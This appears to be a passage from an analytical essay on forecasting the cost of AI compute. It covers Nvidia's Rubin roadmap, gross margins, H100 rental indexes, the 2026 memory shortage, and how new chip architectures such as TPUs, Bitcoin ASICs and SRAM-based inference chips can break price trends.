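The best reason to give a roadmap less weight is that it lacks prices, which can remain unknown even after a chip has shipped. Nvidia reported Rubin's revenue but not the number of chips sold, so no one can calculate an average price. Nvidia also plans to change prices for its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027, but Tom's Hardware notes that it hasn't disclosed how large the changes will be or which products they will affect. Kwon reports that Nvidia hasn't settled on a price for Rubin Ultra.

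Knowing a chip's design doesn't narrow down its price much, because much of the price depends on what buyers will pay. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so its production costs were about a quarter of its revenue.

Shrinking number formats are a smaller problem, because a careful reader can correct for them. From the B200 to Rubin, 4-bit speed rises fivefold, from 10,000 to 50,000 trillion operations per second. But ServerNews lists the 50,000 for inference (running a finished model) and only 35,000 for training. It also lists 2,000 trillion for TF32, a format that Nvidia's tensor cores have usually run at half the 16-bit speed, so Rubin's 16-bit speed should be about 4,000 trillion. That is only 1.8 times the B200's 2,250 trillion.

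R&D World similarly warns that Nvidia's rating for the Rubin Ultra rack can't be compared directly with supercomputer rankings, which use 64-bit numbers. The rating of 15 exaflops (15 million trillion operations per second) is higher than the largest supercomputers' scores, but it is for lower-precision numbers.

Hardware delays affect cost estimates less than their news coverage suggests. If performance per dollar grows 43% a year, a three-month delay makes computation about 9% more expensive than planned at that date, and a one-year delay makes it 43% more expensive. The uncertainty about price is larger. Nobody outside Nvidia and its customers could say with confidence whether Rubin would cost $50,000 or $80,000, a difference of 60%.

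A chip seller has reasons both to exaggerate its roadmap and to keep it accurate. It gains if customers wait for its next chip instead of buying a rival's, and as The Next Platform observes, large customers invest in roadmaps more than in single products. Nvidia said in November 2026 that its "roadmap is on track", after the reports about the Rubin Ultra rack. But a company that exaggerates its next chip gives customers a reason to put off buying the current one, and they will find out the truth within two years. The record suggests that the bias lies mostly in which figures Nvidia puts on the slide, such as the 4-bit inference speed, which is accurate but also the most flattering number available.

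Company plans are too short to use for long forecasts, since one that ends in 2028 gives little information about 2035. The ITRS made projections 15 years ahead, but its clock-speed figures show that the later years of such a roadmap can be unreliable.

Finally, roadmaps seldom set the estimate because the trend already reflects them. Nvidia's past chips were once on roadmaps too, so a trend line fitted to them assumes that new generations will keep arriving, each much better than the last. A forecaster who applies that trend and then adds further improvement because Rubin is coming has counted Rubin twice. The industry plan was tied even more closely to the trend, because equipment makers and chip makers used it as a shared schedule.

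But this argument shows only that a roadmap adds no information when it announces a typical improvement. If the next generation improves by clearly more or less than usual, the roadmap may contain information that the trend doesn't.

### Seeing the next generation early

A roadmap would have helped a great deal in mid-2024. Epoch AI's price series had grown only about 6% a year since the start of 2023 and did not yet include Blackwell. Nvidia had already published Blackwell's speeds, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told CNBC that a chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

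At 16 bits, the B200 was 2.3 times as fast as an H100, which cost about $30,000. Performance per dollar would therefore be 1.7 to 2.3 times the H100's. By the end of 2025, the market average was 2.3 times. The 6% trend would have implied about 1.1 times.

This case was unusually favourable for the roadmap for two reasons. Huang had given a price, though in an interview and not in the plan itself, and the roadmap is being compared with a trend fitted to a year and a half of flat data. A forecaster using a longer-run rate of 40% a year would have expected a gain of about 1.7 times by the end of 2025, which is the bottom of the roadmap's range.

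Roadmaps are even more useful for questions that don't involve price. Someone planning a data centre needs to know how much power and cooling each chip will require and when it will arrive. The Next Platform gives this as the reason Nvidia resumed publishing long-range plans in 2023, when customers were trying to arrange land, power, cooling and money at the same time.

Forecasters of supply use planned chips in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) projects the compute of unfinished data centres partly from the number of Rubin chips it expects them to hold. These projections still change a lot. In October 2026, Epoch AI lowered the number of Rubin chips it expected at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and the site's projected compute fell by 39%.

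### A forecast built on named chips

The compute forecast that the AI Futures Project published with AI 2027 in April 2025 uses named chips more than most forecasts do. The project expected Rubin to be the standard chip of 2027, with 6,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, six times the H100's speed. To reach that speed from the B200's, it assumed a chip 1.2 times as large, a gain of 1.7 times from a newer manufacturing process and a gain of 1.1 times from everything else.

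It then divided the sixfold gain by 2.4, because Rubin would use about 2.4 times as much silicon as the H100. That left a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over three years, or 1.35 times a year. This matched the historical rate from Epoch AI that the forecast had started with, so the named chips confirmed the estimate without changing it.

The forecast was right about timing but wrong about speed. If Rubin's 16-bit speed is about 4,000 trillion operations per second, the forecast was 50% too high. At 4 bits it was too low, with a predicted gain of 2.4 times over the B200 and an actual gain of 3.5 to 5 times. Nvidia apparently devoted much of the new silicon to short number formats, which could not have been predicted from chip size and manufacturing process. Nvidia had released details of Rubin a few weeks before publication, but the forecast did not include them.

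For prices, the forecast had to rely on past chips and judgement. It assumed that the B200 cost 1.3 times as much as the H100 and ran 2.5 times as fast, giving 1.9 times the performance per dollar after about 20 months. The later figures were guesses that the next doubling would take 24 months and that fierce competition for chips would limit the gain in 2027 to 1.2 times. Together, these figures average about 1.4 times a year, again close to the trend.

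It also guessed that, including each chip's share of the server cost, a B200 would cost $50,000 and a version of Rubin Ultra with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth would cost $100,000. At those prices, the Rubin Ultra would provide only 20% more bandwidth per dollar.

### Cotra's admission

Ajeya Cotra preferred trends in her 2020 forecast partly for convenience, since she had not read the industry's technical forecasts. Hadshar quotes her as saying that she hadn't interviewed any hardware experts either. She thought short- and medium-term price forecasts still had "low-hanging fruit", and expected that talking to an expert could easily change her mind.

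Reading hardware roadmaps might not have improved Cotra's estimate. The "More Moore" targets of that time amount to growth of 11 to 16% a year, compared with her 32%, and growth since then has been faster still. One team in the 2022 forecasting tournament did cite "More Moore", but as evidence of a slowdown.

An interview might have been more useful than the documents, since her technical adviser's view of the A100 had correctly suggested a shorter doubling time.

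### Combining the two

A forecaster can take the speed from the roadmap, assume a range of prices for the next chip, and use the trend from there on:

cost after *t* years = cost today × (*p* ÷ *s*) ÷ (1 + *g*)^(*t* − *n*)

Here *s* is the new chip's speed divided by the old one's in the same number format, *p* is its price divided by the old one's, *n* is the number of years between their launches, and *g* is the trend. The years are counted from launch to launch because counting from the last months of the old chip's life would squeeze the new chip's whole gain into a short period and make progress look too fast.

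If a job cost $100 million on B200s when they began to ship in volume, around the start of 2025, the trend alone, with *g* at 43%, implies a cost of $17 million at the start of 2030. A B200 costs about $40,000 in Zheng and colleagues' price data, and Rubin reached volume about 1.75 years after the B200. The table shows the combined estimate for the start of 2030.

| Assumed price of Rubin | 16-bit job (*s* = 1.8) | 4-bit training (*s* = 3.5) | 4-bit inference (*s* = 5) |
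|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $22 million | $11 million | $8 million |
| $60,000 | $26 million | $13 million | $9 million |
| $80,000 | $35 million | $18 million | $13 million |
| $100,000 | $44 million | $22 million | $16 million |
| Price at which Rubin is on trend | $38,000 | $75,000 | $107,000 |

The lowest price is based on a rise like the one from the H100 to the B200, and $80,000 is based on a doubling, as AI 2027 guessed for Rubin Ultra. The highest price allows for expensive memory.

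The last row is the most useful because it requires no guess about the price. A 16-bit job is on trend only if Rubin costs less than the B200 did, which is very unlikely with memory in short supply, so anyone who has to run such a job should raise the forecast. For 4-bit inference, Rubin beats the trend at every price in the table, so the forecast should come down. For 4-bit training, the plausible prices lie on both sides of $75,000, so the trend can stand until buyers report what they pay.

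All of this assumes that peak speed limits the job. A job limited by memory bandwidth runs only 2.4 times as fast on Rubin as on the B200, since bandwidth rises from 8 to 19.2 terabytes per second. The late cut in Rubin's bandwidth from 22 terabytes per second made computation about 15% more expensive for such a job, although peak speed didn't change.

### When an announcement should change the estimate

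Many roadmap announcements should not change the estimate. Rubin Ultra is twice as fast as Rubin because, as The Next Platform explains, it has four GPU chips in a package instead of two. Since the added speed comes from added silicon, there is no reason for the price per operation to fall. The same applies to the planned Rubin Ultra rack, which would be about four times as fast as a Rubin rack, with twice as many packages, each holding twice as many chips.

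The cut in Rubin Ultra's memory could matter more than its doubled speed. Li (2026) notes in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that cloud companies and AI developers may have to reconsider how many GPUs a large model needs. If a model no longer fits in the memory of the planned number of chips, its owner has to buy more, which raises the bill even though the specified performance per dollar stays the same.

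An announcement deserves more weight when buyers can already place orders, because the date is nearly certain and prices start to leak. Even then, the gain takes time to reach the average buyer. Blackwell took about a year from its first sales to reach 79% of spending.

A roadmap also deserves more weight in a short forecast. In the table, Rubin raises the five-year estimate by a factor of up to about 2.6 or lowers it by a factor of up to about 2.1, but the change is less than 1.5-fold for a 4-bit job if the price is $80,000 or more. A price forecast is ordinarily uncertain by about 1.5-fold either way after one year and about sixfold after ten. Adjusting for Rubin is therefore worthwhile for a purchase in 2027 or 2028, but the choice of growth rate matters much more in a forecast for 2036.

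## When prices leave the trend without a new design

Compute prices can depart from their trend even when chip designs don't change, because they also depend on sellers' profits and on how many chips the industry can make. In early 2026, for example, a shortage pushed rental prices for the H100, then four years old, back up to their level of two years earlier.

### Cost and margin

A seller's gross margin is the share of the sale price that remains after production costs. Rearranging that definition gives

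price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000 at a 75% margin and for $20,000 at a 50% margin. Cutting the margin this way saves buyers as much as 1.7 years of Epoch AI's 49% trend, without any technical progress.

At most, cutting the margin from 75% to zero would reduce the price to a quarter of its current level, a drop equal to about 3.5 years of the trend. Price increases have no such limit, and raising the margin from 75% to 87.5% would double the price.

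Nvidia reported a margin of 75.5% for the financial year that ended in January 2025, 71.3% for the following year, and 74.8% most recently. At constant production cost, a drop from 75.5% to 71.3% lowers prices by 15%, about as much as the trend does in five months. Since the margin has stayed near three quarters, it probably explains little of the recent price decline. But anyone who extends the trend for five years is assuming that buyers will still pay about four times the production cost in 2031.

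The margin on the chips themselves may be higher. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a margin of about 80%, which implies a price of $32,000. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns most of its Blackwell revenue from boards and larger assemblies, which probably have lower margins. If competition cut the chip's margin from 80% to 50%, its price would fall by 60%.

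### The rent of an H100

Rental prices react to shortages faster than sale prices do. The longest consistent series of H100 rental prices comes from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 cloud companies and customers about their contracts. The table gives the range covering the middle half of prices for a one-year contract, taken from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and the midpoint of each range.

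| Period | Rent per GPU-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| First half of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

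Rents started high because chips were scarce in 2023. Supply then caught up. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly spending on the H100 line rose about twelvefold between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024. Cloud companies had spare GPUs and competed on price to earn what they could before the next generation arrived.

Most people in the market expected H100 rental prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips spread. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, demand for H100s held firm in late 2025, as more people used open-weight models and AI companies needed more chips to serve their customers. AI agents that work through long tasks added to demand in early 2026. At the same time, a jump in memory prices made new servers more expensive, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped planned purchases. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or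 three years earlier.

A forecaster who watched only advertised prices could have missed this turn. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that combines its survey with cloud and marketplace prices and gives the largest clouds the most weight. The index stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, although on-demand H100s had sold out by February. Cloud companies rarely change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises they run out of chips before they raise prices.

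Rents kept rising after April. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites an index from the data company Silicon Data in which the H100 went from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. Two October articles cite figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from another provider, Ornn Data, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the H100's rise since January at 35%, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 54%. The second article also reports that H100 rents in Ornn's data fell about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis found contract rents rising by a third. Rents have clearly risen since spring, but a single index is unreliable for any one month.

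Newer chips helped renters less than the purchase trend would suggest. A B200 cost about $5.65 an hour in August 2026 on Silicon Data's index. It is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so the work an H100 does in an hour cost about $2.50 on a B200. An H100 cost $3.06 an hour on the same index in September 2024, according to *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025). Rented 16-bit computation therefore became about a fifth cheaper in nearly two years, while a 43% yearly gain in computation per dollar would have halved its cost.

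### Why rental, purchase and in-house prices differ

The H100's purchase price fell only 13% between 2023 and 2025 in Epoch AI's data, while its one-year rent fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025. Nvidia sets the purchase price and could keep it high while it moved its customers to Blackwell. The rent depends on competition between cloud companies that already own the chips. When there are too many chips, an owner will accept any rent that covers electricity and other running costs, because the purchase money is already spent. In a shortage, the rent rises to whatever the most eager customer will pay.

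A buyer pays for all the years a chip will be useful, while a one-year renter pays only for the coming year. A shortage that people expect to end soon should therefore raise rents more than purchase prices.

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin on the chips they design for themselves. If Nvidia's margin on the H100 is 75%, an H100 sold at production cost would have about four times its actual performance per dollar. The margin may therefore account for much of the TPU v6e's nearly sixfold lead. Epoch AI notes that Google and the chip company Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs to outside customers. Those customers will pay more than Google does, but their purchases could push Nvidia's margin down.

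A shortage can raise compute rental prices by half while hardly changing costs for a company that makes its own chips, as long as the company bought its memory and manufacturing capacity in advance.

### The memory shortage

Memory is the largest part of an accelerator's production cost. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of component spending on AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Epoch AI says the later figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if its cost estimates all err in the least favourable directions. Much of the increase probably came from chips having more memory, since the B200 has 2.4 times as much as the H100.

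Memory prices then rose steeply. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, were on track to reach about five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026, and those for LPDDR5, a low-power counterpart, about four times. It later estimated that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year.

The price of the HBM that Nvidia buys must have risen much less. Epoch AI estimates that the B200 contains $2,900 of memory. If that cost had risen fivefold, the chip would cost $18,000 to make, and its margin at a price of $32,000 would be 44%. Nvidia expects its margin to fall far less. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, spoke in August of "extreme pricing conditions" in memory and forecast a margin of 71 to 72% by the end of the financial year.

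The effect of memory prices on chip prices depends on how Nvidia passes on the cost. If B200 memory doubled in price, a B200 would cost $9,300 to produce instead of $6,400. Keeping the margin at 80% would raise the chip's price by 45%, to $46,500. Adding only the extra $2,900 would raise it by 9%.

Nvidia's guidance looks more like the second policy. If its margin falls from 75% to 71.5% at unchanged prices, production costs have risen from 25% to 28.5% of those prices. Raising prices by 3.6% would then bring the margin up to 72.5%, the middle of the range Kress gave in November for the next financial year, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. This assumes the same mix of products and stable memory costs. Kress expects memory to get more expensive again in 2027, so the actual price increase will probably be larger.

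According to *Nvidia Aktie*, Kress explained that Nvidia is still filling existing orders on the old terms, so the price increase will also arrive late. A price series that ends in 2026 will therefore miss it, even though Nvidia has already announced it.

Memory prices affect whole servers more than chips because servers also contain ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised prices by much more than their component costs had risen. Castellano, who writes a newsletter on semiconductors, relays a SemiAnalysis projection that memory, which made up 10–15% of the cost of Nvidia systems two years ago, will make up over 30% by the end of 2026 and over 40% in 2027. If higher memory prices cause the whole change, a system will cost about 25% more at the end of 2026 than it otherwise would, and 46% more in 2027. A 46% increase would offset almost a year of the price trend, but that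 figure is probably too high because newer systems also contain more memory.

A more dramatic forecast is harder to believe. 聯合新聞網's *成本高漲、毛利率往下滑 輝達證實伺服器將漲價* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects memory to grow from 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while total spending grows 50%. Spending on everything except memory would then fall by about 9%. But Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% over roughly the same period, and memory costs could explain only part of that growth.

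SK Hynix, one of the three big makers of this memory, has said the shortage may last through 2030. Sellers have a reason to say this, because worried customers sign long contracts, so the behaviour of buyers is better evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's supply commitments grew from $119 billion to $390 billion within two quarters of 2026, and that Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Kress said the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia evidently doesn't expect memory to become plentiful soon, but it can sign contracts to secure supply without predicting what memory will cost in 2030.

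### Packaging and power

Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit, limited the supply of AI chips before the memory shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both HBM and CoWoS, the main packaging process, in 2025. They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor manufacturing.

Packaging, however, accounts for only about $1,100 of the B200's $6,400 production cost, so doubling the price of packaging would add 17% to that cost and about 3% to a $32,000 sale price. A packaging shortage raises chip prices mainly by limiting supply, which lets sellers charge more for each chip.

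The packaging shortage eased quickly as capacity grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. H100 rental prices fell during those two years, probably in part because of the extra capacity. The next limit may be the manufacturing of the processors themselves, because Epoch AI expects chips such as Rubin to take up a larger share of the most advanced production lines.

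Electricity prices also have a small direct effect. Doubling them would raise the hardware and energy cost of a training run by about 9%, based on Cottier and colleagues' figures. A lack of grid connections can raise prices more, because new chips sit idle and customers compete for the old ones. There is no good estimate of the size of this effect. The closest evidence is a Chinese price quote in SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, where a provider raised its rental price because data centres had become more expensive and more customers were interested. The article doesn't give the contribution of each.

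### A change of level or a change of slope

Cryptocurrency booms caused earlier GPU shortages in 2017 and 2021, when many cards sold for about twice their official price. Cryptocurrencies crashed in 2022, Ethereum stopped using GPUs for mining that September, and card prices came down. Chips kept improving during the shortages, so buyers who waited lost at most a year or two of progress.

Those booms temporarily changed the level of prices. A change in the trend's slope would make prices fall more slowly for years, so the extra expense compared with the original trend would keep growing. The table compares the two effects for a job that costs $100 million today.

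| Case | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues at 49% a year | $67 million | $14 million | $1.9 million |
| Price doubles, then returns to trend within three years | $134 million | $14 million | $1.9 million |
| Price doubles for good, then falls at the old rate | $134 million | $27 million | $3.7 million |
| Growth slows to 25% a year | $80 million | $33 million | $11 million |

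The slowdown raises costs only slightly after a year, but after about four years it raises them more than the permanent doubling does. It is also hard to detect. With a yearly volatility of 0.2, a forecaster would need about five years of prices to distinguish 25% growth from 49% with reasonable confidence. With a volatility of 0.3, they would need about twelve years.

Data on memory makers' profits and production costs can show sooner whether the trend's slope has changed. If profits have risen while the cost of making a gigabyte has not, new factories and competition can bring the price down again. A fivefold price rise in a year is almost certainly due mostly to scarcity, because production methods don't get that much worse. If the cost of making a gigabyte stopped falling, the slope would have changed. Memory is 63% of component cost, so if its cost per operation stayed flat while the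 other components became a third cheaper per operation in a year, the chip would become only about 12% cheaper to make per operation.

The rates on long leases show how customers and owners expect rents to change. In October 2026 the Chinese provider asked 84,000 yuan a month for a five-year lease on an eight-GPU H100 server, while another quote for a one-year lease was 87,000. If both sides had expected rents to fall by a third each year, as the 49% trend implies, the five-year rate should have been about 46,000.

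Sale prices allow a similar test. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a seller asked 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server that rented for at most 85,000 yuan a month, so the price was at least 40 months' rent. If rents fell by a third each year, the server's total future rent would equal about 36 months at the current rate, and the buyer would never recover the price.

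These are asking prices from China, where American export controls make H100s scarce, and SMM warns against relying on a single sale quote. The prices suggest that Chinese sellers expect the scarcity to last for years, which is different from slower technical progress.

### Whether shocks average out

Someone who relies on the long trend may reply that shortages and gluts cancel out over time, which is true of the average growth rate. If shocks are independent and yearly volatility is 0.2, the typical error in average growth shrinks from about 20 percentage points over one year to about 4.5 over 20 years.

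A buyer's costs depend on the price, though, and if the price follows a random walk, forecast errors accumulate. With the same volatility, the typical error grows from about 20% after one year to a factor of 2.4 after twenty. Shocks cancel out only if something returns the price to its old trend, as new factories do after a shortage.

Shortages and gluts can't be relied on to cancel out over the next one to three years. A company that needs chips in 2027 pays the 2027 price, even if a glut lowers prices later. Three years wasn't long enough for H100 rents either. They fell by about 21% a year from early 2023 to October 2025, but by only 8% a year from early 2023 to April 2026, because the longer period begins and ends in a shortage.

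A five-year forecast depends on how long the shortage lasts. If SK Hynix is right about 2030, a forecast for 2029 or 2030 should still include some of the extra cost. A buyer who spreads purchases over the period is less exposed than one who buys everything at once.

The effects of shortages mostly average out in forecasts of ten years or more. Even a permanent doubling of the price sets the trend back by only 1.7 years, and a doubling is small compared with the uncertainty in a ten-year forecast, which is a factor of ten in either direction. But a change in the trend's slope doesn't average out, however long the forecast.

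A shortage can also distort the starting price of a long forecast. The one-year rent of an H100 rose 41% between October 2025 and April 2026. If that rise is temporary, a forecast that starts from the April rent will be 41% too high in every year after the shortage ends.

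## When a new chip architecture breaks the trend

A new architecture can permanently lower the cost of compute by getting more computation from the same silicon, whereas shortages and profit margins change the price of existing chips. But price trends already include the gains from many design changes, so a forecaster who adds an extra gain for every new design will count some gains twice.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast includes a large gain from chip design. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks the 144-fold gain she thought possible over about 20 years into three factors: threefold from better transistors, sixfold from chip designs suited to deep learning, and eightfold from cheaper production and sales. On a logarithmic scale, design accounts for more than a third of the total gain and transistors for less than a quarter.

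### Three tests

A trend absorbs a design change if changes of similar size occurred about as often in the past data. Three tests help to pick out the changes that it doesn't absorb:

- Does the change alter the growth rate or only the level? A one-time tenfold gain is worth 5.8 years of the 49% trend, however long the forecast. But if a new design improved by 70% a year while the old one improved by 49%, its advantage would double every 5.3 years.
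- Does it make the speed measure incomparable? If two chips perform different kinds of operation, or reach very different shares of their peak speeds, FLOP/s per dollar no longer shows which one does a job more cheaply.
- Does it win enough spending to matter? A chip that few people buy hardly changes what the average dollar gets.

The old trend is still usable if a new architecture shifts the level of prices but not their rate of change, the old measure still works, and the new design attracts little spending. If the new design takes most of the spending, or the old measure stops working, the forecaster should start a new series with the new design.

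### From CPUs to GPUs

In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford University trained large neural networks up to 70 times as fast on a GPU as on a dual-core CPU. The next year, engineers at Intel, which makes CPUs, argued that such comparisons often used badly tuned CPU code. They tuned both the CPU and GPU code for 14 common calculations and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average.

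Two later projects allow a rough comparison of hardware costs. In 2012 Google trained a network with about a billion connections on 16,000 CPU cores, and a year later Ng's group trained a network of that size on three machines with GPUs. Press reports put the hardware costs at about $1 million and $20,000, a 50-fold difference. Better software probably accounted for some of the difference.

Most of this gain was a one-time jump, but the growth rate changed too. *Transformative AI and Compute* shows that CPU speeds kept pace with transistor counts until about 2005 and then fell behind. GPUs kept improving because they can use extra transistors to do more calculations at once. Both kinds of chip performed 32-bit operations, so the same measure of speed still applied. Spending also moved to GPUs. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two gaming GPUs, won a major contest, and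 AI researchers switched to GPUs within a few years.

Someone who extrapolated from CPU prices in 2009 would have greatly overestimated the cost of training a neural network in 2013. Evidence for a lower estimate was available, because GPUs were already on sale and researchers had measured their performance about three years before most of the field switched to them.

### Matrix units and Google's TPUs

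Nvidia's tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, abruptly lowered the price of 16-bit speed in 2017. They also made speed a less reliable measure, since trends for different number formats diverged. Nearly all AI spending moved to tensor cores very quickly because Nvidia built them into GPUs that AI developers were going to buy anyway.

In 2015, Google put the first TPU, a chip with a large matrix unit, into its data centres. Its engineers reported that the TPU ran trained networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of the time. Part of that gain came from using 8-bit integers, while the GPU used 32-bit floating-point numbers. The first TPU couldn't train networks, and nobody outside Google could buy one. Nvidia soon added matrix units to its GPUs, which is probably one reason the GPU trend remained useful.

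A rival design can lower prices even if no one buys it. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet before deploying any TPUs, because it could threaten to buy them. A 30% saving equals about eleven months of the 49% trend. The claim is hard to check, since a customer as large as OpenAI might have got a discount anyway, but it illustrates how the spending test can miss an effect of competition.

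### Bitcoin's single-purpose chips

Bitcoin miners compete to calculate one fixed function, SHA-256, as many times as possible. From 2013 they could buy chips that did nothing else. According to figures from manufacturers and miners, a good earlier gaming GPU calculated the function about 400 million times a second and cost just under $400. The first Avalon mining machine did more than 60 billion calculations a second and cost about $1,300. It therefore did roughly 50 times as many calculations per dollar, with a similar gain per unit of electricity.

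The growth rate also rose for a few years as mining chips moved from old manufacturing processes to the newest ones. That source of growth ended once the chips had caught up. By mid-2016 the best machines did about 100 times as much work per unit of electricity as the first Avalon machine.

FLOP/s was useless for measuring mining chips because they perform no floating-point operations. Miners who kept their GPUs lost money, so essentially all spending went to single-purpose chips.

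AI hasn't had a break like this because it has no single function that a designer could build into a chip. *Transformative AI and Compute* makes this point but predicts orders-of-magnitude gains if chip makers design for one specific AI architecture. That is a reason to track how much AI models still differ in the operations they use.

### The argument against a single trend line

Some hardware researchers argued in 2026 that AI chips have become too varied for one trend line. Peak speed and useful speed tended to rise together when nearly all AI ran on GPUs and similar chips, but they may not across designs with different bottlenecks.

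Most of the new designs are for inference. A language model first reads the whole prompt, a stage called prefill that takes a lot of calculation. It then writes its answer one token at a time, which is called decode. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* explains that the chip has to load the model's weights (the numbers that define it) from memory for every token, so decode speed depends mainly on moving data. For one user,

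tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

If a model needs 100 gigabytes read from memory for each token, a B200 with 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth can generate at most 80 tokens a second. Groq's chips raise this limit by putting fast memory, SRAM, on the processor itself. A current Groq chip reads 150 terabytes per second, which would allow 1,500 tokens a second if the model fit in its SRAM. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's first chip had only 230 megabytes of it, so holding the same model would take more than 400 of those chips.

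Cerebras also uses SRAM, on a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer. Its supply is limited partly by how many of these wafers its manufacturer can produce. These designs don't need high-bandwidth memory for the model's weights, so the current shortage of that memory should affect their cost less than it affects a GPU's.

d-Matrix places the calculating circuits close to the memory, which saves power that a GPU spends moving data. Taalas wires a particular model into the silicon. Such a chip is worth little once its owner wants a different model, which shortens its working life. If the owner replaces it after one year while a GPU lasts four, the chip must perform four times as many operations per second per dollar to match the GPU's hardware cost per operation.

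The researchers propose replacing the single trend line with a model for each architecture. Each model would record the current bottlenecks in the architecture itself, in its design and manufacture, and in its deployment, and estimate how much performance would rise if engineers removed each bottleneck. Design work, for instance, may be getting faster. According to Computertrends, Amazon says its AI agents did in about a week what had taken engineers months, and produced a circuit almost 30% more energy-efficient.

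The proposal is at an early stage and includes no testable forecasts. The researchers also concede that GPUs will probably dominate until 2028, so extrapolating from them until then may not cause large errors. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a ten-year forecast than against a two-year one.

### The measure already fails for GPUs

The complaint about the speed measure seems right, but it also applies to ordinary GPUs. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's index of chips' capacity to run AI agents, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once during long tasks. In the modelled workload, each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones.

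On this index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). A GB300 costs roughly 1.6 times as much as an H100, so it provides about 15 times as much of this kind of inference per dollar. Epoch AI's price series, which uses peak speed, puts the gain at 2.33 times. Part of the difference comes from linking GPUs in groups of 72 instead of eight, which multiplies each GPU's capacity by about 1.9 with the same silicon.

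These are modelled figures. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. The gain also looks like a one-time jump, since the index rises eightfold from the H200 to the GB300 but only about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to its successor, Vera Rubin. Extrapolating the recent 4.6-fold yearly growth in total inference capacity would probably be too optimistic.

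Nvidia gives a far larger figure for the same step. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports company measurements in which Vera Rubin produces tokens for agents at one thirty-fifth of the GB300's cost. A forecaster could hardly use both figures in one trend, and the gap between them is a reason for caution in comparing inference costs at all.

### Cost depends on the speed of service

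An AI company can run a chip to serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, speeding up each user's output from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cuts the GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. The hourly cost of the GPU stays the same, so each token costs about 30 times as much. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off, accounting for limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency.

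The cost advantage of a specialised chip therefore depends on the speed each user gets. A chip with on-chip memory could be ten times cheaper than a GPU at 260 tokens a second but more expensive at 25. Likewise, a 35-fold saving at a speed the older machine can barely reach could be real but of no use to a buyer who runs long jobs overnight. Comparisons are only useful if they fix the model, the task and the speed per user.

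Most published figures for the specialised designs measure speed rather than cost, and they come from the sellers. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, relays Cerebras's claim that its newest system runs models up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. Amazon says that its SRAM chip, which entered a limited preview on 1 December 2026, speeds up one of its models nearly fivefold to 2,200 tokens a second.

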